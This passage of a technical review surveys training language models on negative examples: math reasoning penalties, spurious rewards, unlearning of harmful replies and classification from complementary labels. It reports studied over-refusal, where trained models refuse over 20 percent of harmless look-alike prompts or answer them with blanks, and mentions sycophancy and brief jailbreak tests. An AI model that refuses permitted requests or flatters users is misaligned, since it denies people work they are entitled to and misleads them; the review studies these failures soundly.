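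Their remedy, the negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in a wrong answer by how much penalizing it would lower the likelihood of the correct answers. The score sums the inner products between the token's hidden embedding and the embeddings of the tokens in the correct answers, weighting each product by how similar the two tokens' prediction errors are. Training then reduces the penalty on tokens whose scores exceed a threshold. High-scoring tokens were often part of correct steps, as the words "odd" and "prime" were in the example.

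| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

These accuracy scores are averages over five math benchmarks, with one answer per problem. They are less reliable than the steady pattern suggests, because the two contest benchmarks are very small. In the third row, one additional AIME problem accounts for most of the gain. In the last row, the gain comes entirely from the two contests, and the combined score on the three larger benchmarks fell. The likelihood measurements are stronger evidence than the accuracy scores.

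Deng and colleagues also found that removing the penalties altogether lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 1.3 points. A model can become more accurate even when a correct answer becomes less likely, as long as the lost probability goes to other correct answers.

In *ResRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize NSR for the same problem, which they expect to be worse there because wrong answers carry more weight. For each problem, they find the main directions in which the hidden embeddings of correct answers vary. They then penalize a token in a wrong answer more heavily the further its embedding lies outside those directions. Qwen3-4B trained this way had an average accuracy of 57.0 percent on six math benchmarks, compared with 52.1 percent for Weighted-REINFORCE. Both this method and NTHR need correct answers to the same problem, so neither can help when every attempt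 fails.

### Which mistakes are worth learning from?

Training a model to imitate wrong solutions can improve its mathematical reasoning. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long solutions from a stronger model, all with wrong final answers. The fine-tuned model scored 41.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0 for the standard instruction-tuned version and 52.8 after fine-tuning on correct solutions. The wrong solutions included useful behavior, such as checking a result and trying another approach. The researchers therefore divided each wrong solution into steps, used two other models to check each step, and weakened or reversed the penalty on steps that both models marked correct.

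*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write well-formatted, coherent solutions that end in a wrong answer. In one example, a reward model gave 3.21 to a correct solution, 3.34 to a plausible wrong one and −3.13 to an ordinary wrong one. The researchers then ran DPO on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, pairing correct answers with wrong ones. Only the plausible mistakes improved all three models' average scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 2.03 points, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also among the three.

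Training against obvious mistakes can hurt a strong model. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) trained models on medical exam questions, using randomly chosen wrong options as the rejected answers. DPO scored 14 points below ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B and 8 below on Phi-3-mini, but 7 above on Llama-3.2-3B, which had the weakest prior knowledge.

This can be reconciled with Deng and colleagues' finding that nearly correct answers cause the most displacement, because Di and colleagues always paired the plausible wrong answer with a correct one. Raising the probability of the correct answer can offset the penalty on the steps the two share, leaving more of the net update on the mistake. Negative-only training lacks this offset. A plausible mistake carries the most information about where the reasoning went wrong, but a label on the whole answer doesn't convey it.

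*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to locate the bad tokens without correct answers or labels. The model solves a problem and then writes an instruction that would produce flawed reasoning on it, such as one telling it to act as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy computes the probability of each token in the solution with and without that instruction. Training penalizes only the tokens that the instruction makes more likely, in proportion to the increase.

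The penalty is a bounded form of the unlikelihood loss, $1/(2-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It lowers the token's logit most strongly when $p$ is two thirds, and its effect fades as $p$ approaches 1, where the original unlikelihood loss has its strongest effect. A weak forward KL term, estimated from the sampled tokens alone, limits how far the model drifts. Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger gains for the two larger models are consistent with the idea that a better model's mistakes are more useful for training, but three models are too few to establish this.

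### Does it work outside Qwen?

Zhu and colleagues name their focus on Qwen models as a limitation, but negative-only training later proved unreliable even within the Qwen family. Tang and colleagues tried it on three Qwen models for 300 steps. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than training on both correct and incorrect answers did. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. The third model, which had been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, became worse at reasoning. Positive-only training also harmed that model.

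Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of samples, compared with four in the original experiments, so their negatives became more off-policy. They also dropped the small entropy bonus that Zhu and colleagues had used. Both changes could have made negative-only training less stable, but neither group tested them separately.

Weighted-REINFORCE has held up better. The next table gives average accuracy across five reasoning benchmarks in Tang and colleagues' tests and six math benchmarks in Lin and colleagues' tests.

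| Model | Tested by | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Tang and colleagues | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Tang and colleagues | 42.5 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Tang and colleagues | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Lin and colleagues | 35.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Lin and colleagues | 53.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Lin and colleagues | 56.2 | 61.9 |

The best weight for correct answers is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues gave them a tenth of the weight of wrong answers, but in a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues got the best validation results when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones.

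All six of these models are Qwen models or are derived from one. The most direct evidence from another family comes from *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. In their experiments, negative-only training helped mainly on tasks where a model already had a high pass@k. On unfamiliar tasks, which for Llama included mathematics, it helped little, even where ordinary RLVR worked. It kept entropy stable, but that did not always make the model more accurate.

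Qwen's strength in mathematics also makes it hard to tell what the labels contributed. When Wu and colleagues rewarded answers at random, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test problems, rose from 40.8 to 57.5 percent. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it to 57.0 percent, and accurate rewards raised it to 71.0, so more than half of Qwen's improvement didn't require knowing which answers were right. Llama's score fell from 32.5 to 26.8 percent with random rewards and rose to 38.6 with accurate ones.

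Memorized test problems are one suspected cause of the improvement, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such training activates stored answers. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21 percent of the time, while Llama did so 4 percent of the time. But random rewards also improved both models on invented arithmetic operations that showed no sign of leakage. The AIME 2025 problems came out after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so leaked answers can't explain NSR's gain on them.

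*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the improvement also depends on the starting model. The experiment used synthetic arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from early in the next stage, which used more task-focused data. Both checkpoints were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had generated those answers, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points for the earlier checkpoint and 13.7 for the later one. Individual runs varied widely, and the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5 to 57 percent.

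Zhu and colleagues did not run a control that penalized randomly chosen answers at the same rate as wrong ones. On fresh samples, the effects of such random penalties cancel out on average, so any lasting gain would have to come from chance, clipping or the reuse of samples. Without that control, we can't tell how much of NSR's improvement on Qwen came from knowing which answers were wrong.

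## Where else has negative-only training worked, and at what cost?

The math models already had some chance of producing a right answer, but a language model that has never learned to refuse a harmful request has no safe answer to fall back on. Training that suppresses its usual reply may therefore make it produce nonsense.

### Harmless but not helpful

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were willing to accept nonsense. They argued that a developer who can't afford human-written answers should first stop the harmful ones, because a single harmful reply can lose a user's trust. They therefore counted a blank or unrelated reply to a harmful prompt as a success. Their loss has three parts:

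$$\mathcal{L} = \epsilon_1 \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \frac{\epsilon_2}{|R|}\sum_{y' \in R} \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) \;+\; \epsilon_3 \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_n, y_{n,<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n, y_{n,<t})\big)$$

The first part is gradient ascent on a harmful answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second trains the model to respond to the same prompt with answers to other, ordinary questions, drawn from a set $R$. The third is a forward KL penalty at each token of an ordinary answer $y_n$ to an ordinary prompt $x_n$. The constants $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ weight the parts. Nobody had to write a good answer to a harmful prompt, but the second and third parts anchor the model to ordinary answers.

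The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the ordinary ones from TruthfulQA. The table shows the results for OPT-1.3B, a small model without safety training, and includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for comparison. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in replies to new harmful prompts, and the last column is a reward model's score for answers to ordinary questions. All three gradient ascent runs include the KL penalty.

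| Training | Harmful, training prompts | Harmful, new prompts | Diversity | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent, mismatched answers | 6% | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent, stock refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

The first two gradient ascent versions reduced the rate of harmful replies to new prompts from about 52 percent to between 1 and 4 percent on OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B.

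Unlearning took about 2 percent of RLHF's running time, and Yao and colleagues concluded that it aligned the model better. Gradient ascent without the mismatched answers did beat RLHF on harmfulness, but it left the model giving mostly blank replies, which contain nothing for the harm classifier to flag. With the mismatched answers, the model did slightly worse than RLHF on the training prompts and about equally well on new ones. The comparison covers one small model, and the RLHF run used mostly default settings. The harm classifier had also been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

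The diversity score is a poor guide to whether the replies made sense. After gradient ascent, Llama 2 answered many harmful prompts by repeating the fragment "texttt", yet its diversity score was 0.96. OPT-1.3B, trained with mismatched answers, responded to a question about passing a college final with a remark about pain and belief in a supreme being.

The model gave fluent refusals only when the researchers replaced the mismatched answers with the sentence "I can't assist it." That sentence is a good example written by a person, even though it is the same for every prompt. They point out that a developer could also leave the model alone and have a program replace nonsensical replies with a stock refusal. The negative examples therefore stopped the harmful replies, but the refusals came from the human-written sentence, just as D2O's safer answers came from samples written under moral instructions.

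The harmful replies were also slow to disappear. Under gradient ascent alone, the loss on the listed harmful answers passed 60 after about 200 batches, but OPT-1.3B still gave harmful replies. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then its answers to ordinary questions were nonsense too. The harmful replies probably persisted because the loss measures only the listed answers, and the model can produce many other harmful ones.

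Yao and colleagues also used their method to reduce false answers to misleading questions. On new questions, the share of false answers fell from 45–60 percent to about 10 percent, but the models learned no facts. They only had to distinguish misleading questions from TruthfulQA's straightforward ones and stop answering the misleading ones. The researchers warn of a similar shortcut when harmful and ordinary examples differ in format, because the model can then choose its response by format alone.

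### The cost to harmless prompts

A model that sorts prompts this way will misjudge some of them. One of the supposedly harmful test prompts asked how to lower the risk of being struck by lightning. Llama 2 responded with the repeated fragment after one version of the training and with blank space after the other.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEraser*, measured this problem in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They trained it to forget harmful answers, then asked it questions from the forget set about harmless images. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version. The first two columns of figures come from harmful examples outside the training data.

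| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals | Failures on harmless images | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 10.4% | 0% | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL on retained data | 1.2% | 0% | 100% | 37.7 |
| The same, with harmless look-alikes | 2.8% | 0.3% | 28.9% | 58.3 |
| Stock refusals | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 63.7 |
| The same, with harmless look-alikes | 0.2% | 99.7% | 30.3% | 64.4 |

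The researchers call the failures refusals, but some are probably meaningless replies, because the models trained with gradient ascent never recognizably refused a harmful question. Training on stock refusals preserved the benchmark scores, but the model then refused every harmless pair as well. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had forgotten the prompts rather than the harmful knowledge. To correct this, they also trained the models on the original model's answers to the same questions paired with harmless images. Failures fell only to about 30 percent, even though these examples targeted the problem directly.

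A refusal can also become incoherent partway through. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) prints a reply from a model trained with an earlier method, WAGLE. The reply begins as a polite refusal, then repeats itself with the words out of order, including the phrase "let's topic something else".

Training on written refusals can also cause over-refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with written refusals. The models then refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The researchers attribute this to the two kinds of prompt having similar gradients, so that training on one changes the response to the other. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) adds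 that harmful training prompts contain harmless wording, and that the harmless requests a model rejects are closer to this wording in its hidden states than the ones it accepts. Either negative training or training on written refusals would therefore affect similar prompts. After training on written refusals, a model at least gives the harmless prompt a readable reply, whereas after gradient ascent it may give a blank one.

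Standard benchmarks can miss such failures. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested four methods: Yao and colleagues' method, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, NPO with retained data, and RMU. For the first three, the forget set was only 50 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers used keywords from the forgotten examples to generate harmless questions, such as ones about an ingredient's ordinary uses. Up to 75.2 percent of these questions drew replies with the lowest possible quality score, typically incomplete text or gibberish, although the original model could answer them.

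The figure reached 98.7 percent for questions on unrelated topics, but Ko and colleagues had trained a second model to search for questions that the unlearned model would fail, then kept the worst cases. The result shows that a search can find many such gaps, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would meet one. Training on the failed questions restored some answers, but it conflicted with keeping the harmful content suppressed, and new gaps appeared elsewhere.

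Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, give a better idea of the average damage. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. The table shows the effect of gradient ascent, without retained data, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered the multiple-choice quiz without seeing the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
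|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | × 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | × 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | × 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Passages on other topics were damaged about half as much as the targets, measured on a logarithmic scale. NPO damaged them much less, but it also had less effect on the targets. Across both models tested, NPO and a third method raised perplexity on the forget sets by only 5 to 65 percent, so NPO may have done less damage to other topics partly because it caused less forgetting.

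Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before training, mainly from how similar the forget set was to the other passages. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictor explained about 80 percent of the variation in damage on topics it had not been trained on. A developer could use these predictions to choose which harmless material to protect.

Unlearning can remove earlier safety training. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), gradient ascent made a secret harder to extract but destroyed the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. NPO also weakened the refusals, but less severely.

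### Does suppressed content stay suppressed?

On TOFU and MUSE, models trained with NPO retained some facts even after they stopped producing the original wording. In the Wikipedia experiment, gradient ascent raised perplexity fivefold on the passages the model was meant to forget, but the model still answered more than half of the quiz questions about them. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) summarizes research finding that removal can succeed for one form of a question and fail for another with the same meaning.

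Suppression often extends beyond the training examples. Yao and colleagues' harmful-reply rates were nearly as low on new prompts as on the training prompts. Chen and colleagues tried four kinds of jailbreak, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety training. The two gradient ascent versions that used retained data gave harmful answers in 3.3 to 4.9 percent of cases, and adding the harmless look-alikes lowered all of these rates. These rates are far below the original model's 64 percent on direct questions, but the attacks were not adapted to the unlearned models.

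Unlearning may not last when a model is later changed. *Position* (2026), which argues that people apply the term "machine unlearning" too freely to language models, cites work in which unlearning failed after a model was compressed or given further, harmless training. In tests by Dorna and colleagues, some measures of forgetting also changed after similar treatment. Negative training can therefore make a model less likely to produce harmful or private material in ordinary use, but a developer who releases the model's weights can't rely on it to keep that material out of reach. A low leak rate also doesn't establish that a deletion request has been met.

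### Agents that learn from disapproval

An agent choosing among a few actions is an easier case, because ruling out one of them says more about what to do. PMPO had already learned simulated control tasks from rejected actions with a KL anchor. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, combined human disapproval with imitation learning, in which an agent copies demonstrations. When a person marks action $a$ in state $s$ as bad, their method adds

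$$\alpha\,|h|\,\log(\beta)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

to the imitation loss. Here $|h|$ is the strength of the disapproval, which grows if the person marks the action repeatedly, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. This is the direct penalty with a fixed weight, which is about 2.3 for a single mark at their usual settings.

The penalty competes with imitation. Suppose an agent maximizes the likelihood of every demonstrated action, and the only action demonstrated in some state has one bad mark. If $p$ is that action's probability, the loss is $-\log p + 2.3p$, which is lowest at $p = 0.43$. The penalty lowers the probability from the 1 that imitation alone would give, but the agent still needs good demonstrations to learn what to do instead.

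In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding hidden hazards. It learned from 50 flawed human demonstrations, none of which reached the goal, and between 10 and 50 expert demonstrations, all of which reached it without touching a hazard. A person watched replays of the flawed demonstrations and marked good and bad behavior. The researchers then retrained the agent without the good marks. The table gives success rates for ReCOIL, an imitation method designed for demonstrations of mixed quality. The last column gives the success rate for the better of two simpler methods trained on ten expert demonstrations alone.

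| Route and expert demonstrations | No feedback | Good and bad marks | Bad marks only | Experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the center, 50 | .951 | .988 | .993 | – |
| Through the center, 10 | .855 | .947 | .933 | .801 |
| Along the edges, 50 | .780 | .919 | .938 | – |
| Along the edges, 10 | .592 | .708 | .746 | .883 |

Agents trained without positive feedback did about as well as those trained with it, and the difference between .993 and .988 is too small to matter. But these agents also had expert demonstrations of the whole route. The first agent succeeded 95 percent of the time even without feedback, so most of its ability came from imitation. Negative feedback helped more with avoiding hazards, reducing the share of steps the first agent spent in them from 11.3 to 0.8 percent.

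Disapproval is of little use when few of the flawed demonstrations follow the correct path, as with the route along the edges, because marking their mistakes then reveals little about that path. With ten expert demonstrations, the agent would have done better there by ignoring the flawed ones. Poole and Lee also tested three simulated bodies that had to move below a speed limit. In four of their five tasks, at least one of the simpler methods trained on ten expert demonstrations broke the rules less often than ReCOIL with feedback on the flawed demonstrations.

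## How much does a bad example say about what to do instead?

Disapproval sometimes gave Poole and Lee's agents little information about the right route. Cheng nevertheless argues that rejections are more reliable information than preferences, so alignment research should concentrate on learning what people reject.

The argument is that annotators can more easily say what is wrong with a response than which response is better. Which is better depends on who is asking and why, and on trade-offs between accuracy, tone, length and much else, and a single choice can't record all of this. Cheng blames the lost information for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, since annotators sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. To find a fault, a person can check whether an answer contradicts itself or reveals private data without knowing what the ideal answer would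 be.

Cheng believes that errors of this kind form a finite list. Each prohibition rules out some possible outputs, and later prohibitions never allow them again, whereas two preference judgments can conflict. After enough prohibitions, nearly any remaining output should be acceptable, because pre-training has already taught the model to write competently. Cheng offers no new experiments and concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive examples.

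The argument works better for rules than for labeled examples. A rule against writing malware covers every malicious program, but a label covers only the text it is attached to. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a million labels rule out only a million of them. Any wider effect depends on how the network generalizes. One of Cheng's examples, that Paris is not the capital of Germany, rules out one city, while knowing that Berlin is the capital rules out all the others.

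Prohibitions also interact during training, unlike written rules. Penalizing one fault can make another more common. In one of the chatbot experiments, penalizing copied phrases more than doubled repetition. And an output can be useless without breaking any rule, like the blank replies that Yao and colleagues got from gradient ascent.

### Labels that mean only "not this class"

Image classification offers a simple case of when negative labels suffice. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers trained on images that were each labeled with one class they did not belong to. Such a complementary label identifies the correct class as well as an ordinary label does when there are only two classes, but leaves nine possibilities when there are ten.

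They assume that the label is equally likely to name any of the $K-1$ wrong classes. If image $x$ belongs to class $k$ with probability $p_k(x)$, the label names class $k$ with probability

$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1-p_k(x)}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_k(x) = 1-(K-1)\,\bar p_k(x)$$

The right class for a certain kind of image is therefore the one that never appears in the labels. Identifying it takes many labels on similar images. Ishida and colleagues proved that, for suitable losses and models, the classifier's error approaches the lowest the model can achieve as the number of labels $n$ grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is the best possible rate, although their bound grows quickly with the number of classes.

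Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, allowed some wrong classes to be likelier choices than others. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the probability that the label for an image of class $i$ names class $j$. Then

$$\bar p_j(x) = \sum_i Q_{ij}\,p_i(x)$$

If the trainer knows $Q$ and can invert it, they can compute the class probabilities from the frequencies of the negative labels. Given enough data, minimizing the loss leads to the same classifier as training on true labels. When every wrong class is equally likely to be chosen as the negative label, the loss is $-\log(1-p_{\bar y}) + \log(K-1)$, where $\bar y$ is the class that the label rules out. This is the unlikelihood loss plus a constant. So if the negatives are chosen this way, minimizing the unlikelihood loss can lead to the right answer without any likelihood term.

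Bad examples in language data rarely cover every kind of wrong output. In image classification, if the labels never rule out some class for any image, a classifier that always predicts that class has an unlikelihood loss of zero. Similarly, a model in safety training can avoid the loss by giving blank replies if none of the bad examples is blank. The trainer also has to know how the negative labels arose, which is described by $Q$, the probability of each negative label given the true class. Yu and colleagues estimated $Q$ from 5 or 10 correctly labeled images per class, so their method still used some positive information. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

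| Training labels | $Q$ known | $Q$ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| True classes | 90.8% | – |
| Negatives spread evenly over nine wrong classes | 73.4% | 43.0% |
| Negatives from only three wrong classes for each true class | 85.3% | 84.6% |

A computer generated these negative labels without errors. For *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers chose a wrong class from four random options for each CIFAR-10 image. With the unlikelihood loss, accuracy was 34.8 percent on these labels and 63.8 percent on artificial labels spread evenly across the wrong classes. *CLImage* reports that mistaken labels did the most harm, although only 3.9 percent of the labels named the true class, compared with the 10 percent expected from blind guessing. In preliminary tests with 100 classes, existing methods produced no meaningful classifier even from perfect, evenly spread labels, and a language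 model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

### One fixed negative per example

Even with accurate labels, a loss that is correct on average can fail in training. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, derived an estimate of the ordinary loss from negative labels that works for any loss function. For the usual log-likelihood loss, the estimate for one image is

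$$(K-1)\log p_{\bar y} - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j$$

Dividing this loss by $K-1$ gives gradient ascent on the wrong class plus a forward KL pull toward a uniform distribution, where the KL term has weight $K/(K-1)$. This matches PMPO's objective for a reference model that guesses at random. The weight is just large enough if each image's negatives cover all the wrong classes equally. But by the condition derived earlier for PMPO, an image with one fixed negative needs a weight of $K$. With ten classes, the weight is 1.11 when it needs to be 10, so the loss for such an image has no lower bound.

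In *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020) found that the estimated loss fell below zero as the classifier overfitted its fixed labels, but did not stay negative when they drew new labels for every epoch. On CIFAR-10, the estimator reached 10.9 percent accuracy with one network and 29.1 percent with another, while the unlikelihood loss reached 47.1 and 53.9 percent. The estimator's gradient was right on average, but it varied so much from label to label that any single update was unreliable. The unlikelihood gradient was slightly biased but varied far less.

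### How many bits?

Learning that a statement with probability $q$ is true gives $-\log_2 q$ bits of information. With ten equally likely classes, naming the right one gives $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, while ruling out a wrong one gives $\log_2(10/9)$, or 0.15 bits. About 22 negative labels on different images therefore carry as much information as one ordinary label.

Ishida and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary labels and another on nine times as many negative labels, each naming a class the example does not belong to. With ten classes, nine negative labels carry about 1.4 bits of information, while one ordinary label carries 3.32. On handwritten digits, the classifier trained on negative labels reached 41.1 percent accuracy, and the one trained on ordinary labels reached 61.7 percent. Training on both kinds of label reached 66.9 percent, so the negative labels still helped.

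With ten classes, nine different negative labels on the same image would identify its class. The last label would rule out one of two remaining candidates and so give a full bit of information. Consistent with this, *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) found that treating an image's negative labels as a set gave better results than splitting them up.

The 0.15 bits applies to a learner with no idea of the answer. If a model assigns probability $p$ to an answer, learning that the answer is wrong provides $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits, which is the unlikelihood loss measured in bits.

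| Model's probability for the rejected answer | Information from the label |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0000014 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.15 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 3.32 bits |

Ruling out an answer that the model strongly favors can provide as much information as naming one class out of ten. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.05. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling raises the right one to 0.5. The label supplied the correction, but the model's prior determined which answers gained and by how much. Negative sample reinforcement benefits from both the label and the prior, since it penalizes mistakes that a capable model actually makes. Ruling out the exact string of an off-policy response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ provides almost no information, so anything useful the model learns from it must come from generalization.

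The way people choose negatives can also add information. Suppose there are ten classes, each with three equally likely negatives, and each class serves as a negative for three others. A label then narrows the ten classes to three, giving 1.74 bits of information. This helps explain the 85.3 percent accuracy that Yu and colleagues achieved with restricted negatives. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) makes the same point with a lower bound on classification error that falls as the labels leave less uncertainty about the true class. A learner can use the extra information only if it knows or can estimate how the negatives were chosen.

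### A few hundred wrong answers

The best evidence for Cheng's claim that pre-training supplies the rest comes from multiple-choice questions. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model to predict correct answers and another to predict wrong ones. For each option, they subtracted its log-probability under the second copy from its log-probability under the first, then chose the option with the largest difference. They trained both copies with ordinary likelihood, so neither was at risk of the collapse that gradient ascent causes.

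Hamdan and Yuret tested Mistral-7B on school science questions. Its accuracy was 60.0 percent before training and 66.3 percent after training on correct answers alone. Accuracy rose to 81.2 percent when they took the fine-tuned model's score for each candidate answer and subtracted the score from a second copy trained on wrong answers. Most of the gain appeared within a few hundred examples, and going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points. The results were similar when they replaced the copy trained on correct answers with the original model, so that all the fine-tuning used wrong answers.

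A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for the test, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already contained them. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even unrelated text raised accuracy to about 70 percent, which suggests that some of the gain came from correcting the model's general preference for certain kinds of text.

The test is also easy for a method that learns from negative examples. Each question supplies the right answer among a few options, so the method only has to reject the others. It can't easily generate text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 96.3 percent. A language model wrote the wrong endings in that test, so the second copy may partly have learned to recognize machine-written text.

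### Where do negative updates lead?

When a model writes freely, it isn't given a set of alternatives to choose from. The squeezing derivation covers only one update at a time, so Wang and colleagues' study of negative learning tested whether negative updates push a model in a consistent direction over a whole training run.

Their method, endpoint probing, starts from the finished model. It answers a set of held-out prompts, normally by greedy decoding, and these answers are the endpoints. The researchers then return to checkpoints saved during training. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the endpoints, the score for a training loss $\mathcal{L}$ at a checkpoint is

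$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

A positive score predicts that a small gradient step on $\mathcal{L}$ would make the endpoints more likely. Gradients add, so the score for a composite objective is the sum of a part from raising good outputs and a part from lowering bad ones. The score is a first-order approximation that ignores the curvature of the loss, but it correlated almost perfectly with the effects of actual single steps in the DPO and PPO runs that the researchers checked.

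| Training | Effect of raising good outputs | Effect of lowering bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | – | Toward the endpoints |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Toward | No clear direction |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Toward early, away later | Away early, toward later |
| PPO | Toward | Away |
| GRPO | Toward | Away |

Wang and colleagues used NPO without a retain loss to make two small Llama models forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. The scores were positive at every probed checkpoint over the 70 updates, which they take as evidence of a stable implicit target. But in the larger model, the two gradients became closer to perpendicular as training went on, so they warn that the target may not persist in longer runs.

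The scores should be positive on average almost by construction, because the NPO loss drove the training and the endpoints are the answers the model ended up giving. The scores' consistency over time is more informative than their sign.

The probe also can't show whether the endpoints are good. If training ended with a model that repeated one word, the endpoints would consist of that word, and steady progress toward it would still produce positive scores. On TOFU, the endpoint could be a harmless wrong answer or a paraphrase of the fact the model was supposed to forget. Judging the endpoints requires a separate test of the answers.

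### Changing roles in preference and reward training

On prompts from another dataset, raising the probability of preferred responses in DPO at first moved the model toward the answers it eventually gave, while lowering the probability of rejected ones worked against this. Later in training, the two effects reversed. The same reversal occurred when the model generated new pairs during training.

Wang and colleagues interpret the opposing half as a regularizer because win rates fell when they removed the negative half early or the positive half late. The early result supports this interpretation. The late result is harder to interpret because removing the positive half leaves negative-only training, which can damage a model for other reasons.

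In PPO and GRPO, the negative updates moved the model away from its final answers throughout training, largely offsetting the positive updates. The researchers suggest that this sustains exploration by keeping the model from settling too early on responses that already earn high rewards. They did not measure whether the negative updates led the model to better responses.

The sampling method may explain part of the opposition. With right-or-wrong rewards and fresh samples from the model's full distribution, the two halves would have the same average direction, as they do in negative sample reinforcement. But the PPO runs used top-p sampling, which leaves out unlikely tokens. Raising the probability of samples drawn this way makes a model's predictions more peaked, and lowering it makes them flatter. Endpoints chosen by greedy decoding would favor more peaked predictions. Sampling can't be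 the whole explanation, because two of the three GRPO tasks showed the same pattern with samples drawn at the model's ordinary temperature.

The researchers used these findings to vary the balance during training. Their version of DPO minimizes

$$2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^+ + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^-$$

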